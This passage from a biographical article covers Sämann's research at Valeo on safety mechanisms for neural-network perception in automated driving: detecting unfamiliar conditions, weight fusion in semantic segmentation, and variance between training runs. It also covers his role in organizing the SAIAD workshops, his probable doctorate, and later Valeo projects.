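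They then checked whether images that were reconstructed well were also segmented well. Among individual dawn images the link was very weak, and among unfamiliar images the mIoU even fell as the PSNR rose. The monitor can therefore warn that conditions have changed but not estimate how well the network is segmenting the images.

In another part of the project, Valeo tried a variational autoencoder, a separate network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. It too was trained on Synthia's dawn images. Nagel reports that none of six measures distinguished dawn from winter night, rain, light rain or autumn, and that Valeo could not confirm the method's usefulness. He does not explain why the autoencoder failed when the second decoder worked. Averaging over 50 images may explain the difference, because the second decoder didn't separate single images cleanly either.

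Researchers are still looking for better detectors. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) also uses the distribution of the training data to detect unusual scenes, and adds a foggy version of an existing dataset for testing.

### Ensembles and weight fusion

In 2021 Valeo and Opel worked on a pair of networks in which the second network's training emphasized places where the first was uncertain. This is a variant of the deep ensemble, in which engineers usually train the same network several times from different random starting points, run all the copies on every image and average their outputs. The copies make different mistakes, so the average is usually more accurate and better calibrated than any one of them. But four copies need four times the computation, and Nagel notes that even doubling the running time often rules out use in a product.

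In *Improving Predictive Performance and Calibration by Weight Fusion in Semantic Segmentation* (2022), Sämann and four co-authors average the weights of the networks instead of their outputs. The co-authors were Ahmed Mostafa Hammam of Opel, Andrei Bursuc of the research laboratory valeo.ai, Christoph Stiller of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Groß. Valeo's report mentions a submission to the Asian Conference on Computer Vision, but TU Ilmenau's *conferences international* lists the paper at a 2022 workshop on autonomous driving at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

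For two sets of weights $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$, the fused network has the weights

$$\bar\theta = \alpha\,\theta^{(1)} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta^{(2)} .$$

If a weight is 0.8 in one network and 0.4 in the other, $\alpha = 0.1$ gives a weight of 0.44. The resulting single network runs exactly as fast as either original.

Averaging can also destroy both networks. Suppose each has two filters, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, but in opposite order. Both can produce identical outputs, because the next layer's weights can follow the order. Yet the equal average of each pair of filters is $(0,0)$, which responds to nothing. Sämann and colleagues therefore measure how closely the two sets of weights point in the same direction, using cosine similarity:

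$$\cos = \frac{\theta^{(1)}\cdot\theta^{(2)}}{\|\theta^{(1)}\|\,\|\theta^{(2)}\|} .$$

It is 1 for parallel sets and −1 for the swapped filters. But two nearly identical networks can't learn anything from each other. The team introduced an "oracle test" to measure how different the networks' mistakes are. For each pixel, the test takes the correct class if at least one network predicted it, and then computes the mIoU. A high value means the networks fail in different places.

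The two aims conflict. The team continued training a finished network at ten different learning rates, which set the size of the training steps, and fused each result with the original network. Larger steps increased the oracle value but reduced the similarity. Below a cosine similarity of about 0.925, no choice of $\alpha$ improved on the original network. An intermediate learning rate gave the best result.

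Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), an established method, gives equal weight to several versions of a network saved during training. Sämann and colleagues argue that equal shares work only when the versions are very similar, and search for $\alpha$ in steps of 0.05 instead. In their main experiment they trained each network four times with different random seeds, fused all six possible pairs and averaged the results:

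| Network and dataset | mIoU after fusion | Change in points | ECE after fusion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, BDD100K | 62.24% | +1.10 | 0.034 | −0.031 |
| DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | 73.94% | +0.53 | 0.041 | −0.071 |
| HRNet, BDD100K | 55.57% | +0.79 | 0.111 | −0.002 |
| HRNet, Cityscapes | 69.65% | +0.23 | 0.132 | −0.007 |
| Segmenter, Cityscapes | 70.88% | +0.34 | 0.030 | −0.001 |

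BDD100K, like Cityscapes, is a public collection of street scenes. Every average improved, but calibration improved substantially only for DeepLabV3+. The Cityscapes results are probably slightly better than they would be on unseen images, because the team evaluated on the validation images, which its procedure also uses to select $\alpha$.

The paper describes the networks as trained "from scratch", but DeepLabV3+ and Segmenter both started with parts already trained on other image collections. This shared starting point is probably one reason the networks' weights were similar enough to average, and networks without one might not fuse at all.

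For DeepLabV3+ on BDD100K, precision (the share of the network's detections that are correct) rose by 2.92 points, while recall (the share of real objects it finds) fell by 1.34. Precision also rose and recall also fell on Cityscapes. The fused network makes fewer false detections but misses more real objects, which is the wrong trade-off if the missed object is a pedestrian. However, these figures are averages over all classes, and in a separate test the IoU for people rose from 63.80% to 65.14%.

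On the BDD100K test images, the fusion of four networks reached 62.32%, compared with 62.39% for an ensemble of three and 62.88% for an ensemble of four. Fusion thus comes close to the smaller ensemble in a third of the running time, though it requires no less training. The search for the best shares of three and four networks took a day on two graphics cards.

The most striking gain came on ACDC, a set of images in bad weather and darkness that none of the networks had trained on. Fusing a network with a later version of itself raised the mIoU in snow from 37.28 to 41.56%, while SWA lowered it slightly to 36.94%. But this result came from one pair, chosen from ten candidates. Fusing two separately trained networks raised the mIoU in snow by only 0.39 points and lowered it in rain by 0.36 points. At night the best fused network reached 24.95%, up from 22.08%, a clear improvement but still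 too low for a car to rely on in the dark.

The calibration figures also require caution. The 2022 paper weights every bin equally, however few pixels it holds, so the earlier example with 100 pixels would yield 12.5 points instead of 8. Its values are therefore not comparable with those from 2019. They are also inconsistent with one another. The four unfused DeepLabV3+ networks have an average ECE of 0.065 in one table and 0.194 in another, although their mIoU is 61.14% in both, and the paper does not explain the difference. Fusion lowers the error in each table, but the true size of the error remains uncertain.

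### Separating an effect from chance

Two training runs of the same network never give exactly the same score, so a safety mechanism may look effective only because one run went well. To address this, the weight fusion paper averages results over several runs, which takes a lot of computing time. In the final report, Nagel describes Valeo's attempt to find a faster method, though no paper links Sämann to that attempt.

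Valeo took a trained DeepLabV3+ network, raised the learning rate abruptly and lowered it again over five epochs (passes through the training data), rather than training from scratch each time. Each cycle should produce a somewhat different network. Valeo then compared the spread of these networks' scores with that of separately trained networks.

In the first trial, the scores varied less than those of the separately trained networks, in some cases much less. An engineer who relied on them would underestimate how much scores vary by chance and might credit a mechanism with an effect it does not have. In a second trial, higher learning rates produced more varied networks but lower average scores, and longer cycles had the opposite effect. None of the settings matched separate training. With only five networks per setting, Valeo could not establish how the settings affected the variance, and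 it recommended trying even higher rates and longer cycles.

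## The SAIAD workshops and his present position

Sämann helped build SAIAD, a yearly workshop on the safety of AI perception. According to the biography that SAIAD published for its 2022 edition, he was the main organizer in 2019 and 2020. The acronym stood for Safe Artificial Intelligence for Automated Driving until 2023, when the organizers replaced "Automated Driving" with "All Domains".

### A safety workshop at a vision conference

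The first SAIAD workshop took place on 17 June 2019 in Long Beach, California, at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), which drew a record 9,000 people that year. CVPR workshops are small events with their own speakers and reviewers, and their organizers must apply for a place every year.

The organizers gave their reasons in SAIAD's *Safe Artificial Intelligence for Automated Driving* (2019). Developers turn to deep learning because conventional analytical methods reach their limits in complex traffic. But deep networks are opaque, and the organizers thought researchers largely neglected this problem and aimed only at better performance. They considered such black boxes an enormous risk in a car and called for ways to make networks safer during training, testing and operation. Their criticism also applied to Sämann's first papers, which were about speed and accuracy.

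According to SAIAD's *2nd Workshop on Safe Artificial Intelligence for Automated Driving* (2020), the first workshop had about 150 participants, six keynote speakers and 12 papers, four presented as talks and eight as posters. The speakers included the director of valeo.ai, the head of Uber's automated-driving laboratory in Toronto, a co-founder of the driving company Wayve and a scientist from Google Brain.

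By 2020 the organizers described themselves as part of KI Absicherung. The workshop cannot have originated in that project, which started on 1 July 2019, two weeks after the first edition. Nagel still reports that edition as project work, in a package on following current research and exchanging ideas with other scientists. Valeo had 13 person-months for the whole package. Nagel credits Valeo with leading the workshop's organization, and the biography identifies Sämann as the person mainly responsible.

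For 2020, CVPR cut the number of workshops by about a third but accepted SAIAD again. Opel and Bosch joined the organizing team. Because of the pandemic, the workshop was held online instead of in Seattle, and the organizers posted the talks afterwards. They accepted 13 papers, each with three reviews, and Andreas Bär of TU Braunschweig won the best paper prize. The theme was safety questions in five phases of a network's development. The strategy paper similarly sorts its remedies by stage.

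The 2021 edition had 15 papers, each with three or four reviews. Alex Kendall, who co-designed the SegNet network that Sämann had adapted in 2016, was a panellist.

Nagel writes that participation grew markedly in 2020 and 2021. The number of papers rose from 12 to 13 to 15, but the attendance figures don't show much growth. The first edition had about 150 participants, and the 2021 audience peaked at 150. The total for 2021 was probably higher, since not everyone was there at the peak, but nobody recorded it.

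The workshop also gave the project an audience. Nagel notes that many papers from the consortium appeared there, and the 2020 prizewinner was one of Sämann's co-authors on the project's large survey. Speakers from outside the project included Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, but having a paper accepted at SAIAD was still partly recognition from colleagues. Nagel gives the number of accepted papers but not of submissions, so it is hard to judge how selective the reviewers were.

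### From cars to all domains

The organizers issued their announcements jointly, so they are not evidence of Sämann's personal views. Two other organizers, Peter Schlicht and Fabian Hüger, had co-written the strategy paper with him, which may explain why the announcements often list the same weaknesses as the paper does: poor explainability, robustness and generalization.

In 2021 the organizers added standards, ethics and law to the programme. Engineers need a specification of how an automated vehicle should behave before they can test its behaviour, and writing one raises ethical and legal questions. Standards require AI experts and safety experts to work together, a collaboration that the organizers described as a new field the main conference would hardly discuss. They also wanted to learn which aerospace methods would work in cars.

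The fourth edition moved to the European Conference on Computer Vision in October 2022, with participants on site and online. The organizers had considered but shelved a competition in anomaly segmentation, which means marking objects in an image that do not belong to any familiar class.

Their announcement for that year warned that impressive demonstrations are not statistically significant evidence of safety. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a car meets $n$ pedestrians in a demonstration and detects them all. If its true probability of missing a pedestrian is $p$, and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a flawless run is $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate that still gives a flawless run a 5% chance is the solution of

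$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 encounters with pedestrians without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. To show with the same confidence that the car misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 encounters without a miss. Even then, the result would hold only for similar conditions. The organizers also noted that a changed environment can quickly make a network perform much worse.

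In 2023 SAIAD returned to CVPR under its new name and invited work on robotics, aerospace, medicine and rail traffic as well as driving. The organizers argued that engineers in all these fields need safety mechanisms at the same steps, from the specification to the final safety argument, so they could learn from one another. CVPR's *Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains* gives the aim as "a comprehensive framework for developing safe AI systems for all domains".

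The organizers also said that the committee reflected the wider scope, but eight of the nine organizers named for 2023 had already served in 2022, and most of them worked on cars. The newcomer was Claus Bahlmann, who is listed among the 2025 reviewers as affiliated with Siemens Mobility, a maker of trains and rail technology. Stefan Milz, Sämann's former co-author at Valeo, brought some experience of aviation, since his company Spleenlab also develops software for drones and air taxis.

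The calls for papers by SAIAD (2025) and SAIAD (2026) list the same 11 topics, including certification, uncertainty, unfamiliar input, legal requirements and new ways of evaluating networks. In a summary of one recent edition, the organizers reported papers on the quality of labels and on models that process images and language together. Several papers found that a change in the weather or an obstructed view could severely reduce performance. Sämann studied similar problems with disturbed fisheye images in 2019, and they persist in newer models.

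The workshop may have become shorter. Nagel describes the first edition as lasting a full day, whereas CVPR scheduled the 2025 edition to start at 12.30 p.m. and the 2026 edition for the morning.

### His role, year by year

The 2022 biography describes Sämann as "Product Technical Leader and Expert" in Valeo's research group for automated driving in Germany. He specialized in visual perception with deep learning, led projects on making neural networks safer, served on several programme committees and was working on a doctorate at TU Ilmenau. The workshop documents allow his later position to be followed for another three years:

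| Edition | Conference | Sämann's documented role |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 and 2020 | CVPR | Main organizer |
| 2021 | CVPR | Valeo reports the workshop as its own work but names no individual |
| 2022 | European Conference on Computer Vision | One of 12 organizers |
| 2023 | CVPR | First of nine named organizers |
| 2024 | CVPR | Contact person, with a Valeo e-mail address |
| 2025 | CVPR | First of eight named organizers; reviewer, listed under Valeo |
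| 2026 | CVPR | Not one of the two named organizers or the 54 reviewers |

Sämann is listed first among the organizers in 2023 and in CVPR's *7th Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains (SAIAD)*. The names are not in alphabetical order, which suggests that he still had a leading part. His role as contact in CVPR's *Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains (SAIAD)* (2024) is consistent with this.

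CVPR's *Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains* (2026) lists only Oliver Wasenmüller and Markus Enzweiler as organizers of the 4 June 2026 edition. They are professors at Mannheim and Esslingen respectively, and according to SAIAD, Wasenmüller has been a co-organizer from the start. The list may be incomplete, because CVPR listed only Sämann in 2024 but nine organizers in 2023 and eight in 2025.

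His absence from the 2026 reviewer list is only slightly more informative, because 25 of the 54 reviewers from 2025 were also missing, including his fellow organizers Schlicht and Joachim Sicking. The workshop seems to have been moving away from its origins in the KI Absicherung project. Eight of the 2025 reviewers, including Sämann, had co-written the project's survey, compared with four of the 2026 reviewers.

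He may have stepped back from the workshop, but none of this is evidence that he left Valeo. The company still had a reviewer in 2026, Karl Amende, who had worked with Sämann on his first papers there. The spring 2025 reviewer list still gives Sämann's affiliation as Valeo, and the 2026 documents do not establish where he worked after that.

### The doctorate

Sämann probably completed his doctorate in 2024. That year, TU Ilmenau published a dissertation on autonomous driving titled *Mechanisms to increase the safety of safety-critical Deep Neural Network-based environmental perception*. The university and subject match his, the date fits a doctorate that was under way in 2022, and the phrase "Mechanisms to increase the safety" resembles the wording of the strategy paper.

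Another clue is a short talk that Nagel lists among the results by Valeo and others. Its German title translates as "Mechanisms to increase the assurability of deep-learning-based perception functions for highly automated driving", which is nearly the title of the dissertation. Nagel does not name the speaker, so attributing the talk to Sämann is an inference.

His supervisor was presumably Horst-Michael Groß, with whom he had published since 2019. In *Supervised Doctorates and Diploma, Bachelor & Master Theses*, Gross (2024) lists 40 doctorates up to 16 February 2024. Sämann's is not among them, so if Groß was his supervisor, Sämann had probably not finished by then. The most recent is Martin Simon's. Simon, first author on *Complexer-YOLO*, received his doctorate in 2023 for a thesis on processing point clouds for autonomous driving. A Valeo engineer could therefore combine industrial research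 with a doctorate under Groß.

### Valeo's later projects

Valeo planned to use the results of KI Absicherung in products from 2025. According to Nagel's 2022 plan, the detection of unfamiliar weather, which Sämann studied in his experiment with a second decoder, was meant to improve perception in the driving system Cruise4U. The plan also lists the SAIAD workshops as a way to keep in touch with former project partners. It does not assign any of this work to individuals or show that the detector was ever used in a car.

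Valeo also continued the research on weight fusion in AIthena, an EU project on trustworthy and explainable AI for automated driving. In a profile of Valeo written after a project meeting in November 2023, AIthena describes weight fusion as a safety mechanism against the "DNN insufficiency lack of generalization". These are the strategy paper's terms, and weight fusion is the method of Sämann's 2022 paper. AIthena also lists Kronach, which Sämann and his colleagues gave as his address in 2020, as one of Valeo's three research sites for driving assistance. He may well have taken part, but AIthena names no researchers in the profile.

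At that stage the team had reviewed existing research and was building its first prototypes. It was also working on combining camera and lidar. It helped organize a workshop in Eindhoven on data cards and model cards, which briefly describe a dataset or model for its users.

There is no direct evidence that Sämann works on Safe AI Engineering, the successor to KI Absicherung, although the subject suits his experience. Fraunhofer IKS lists Valeo and Milz's Spleenlab among the partners but does not name individual researchers. The project runs from March 2025 to February 2028 with a budget of €34.5 million and 24 partners. DLR's *When AI takes the wheel* (2025) names DLR and the technology company DXC Luxoft as joint leaders. The partners again use pedestrian detection as their example and test their method in three use cases of increasing difficulty.
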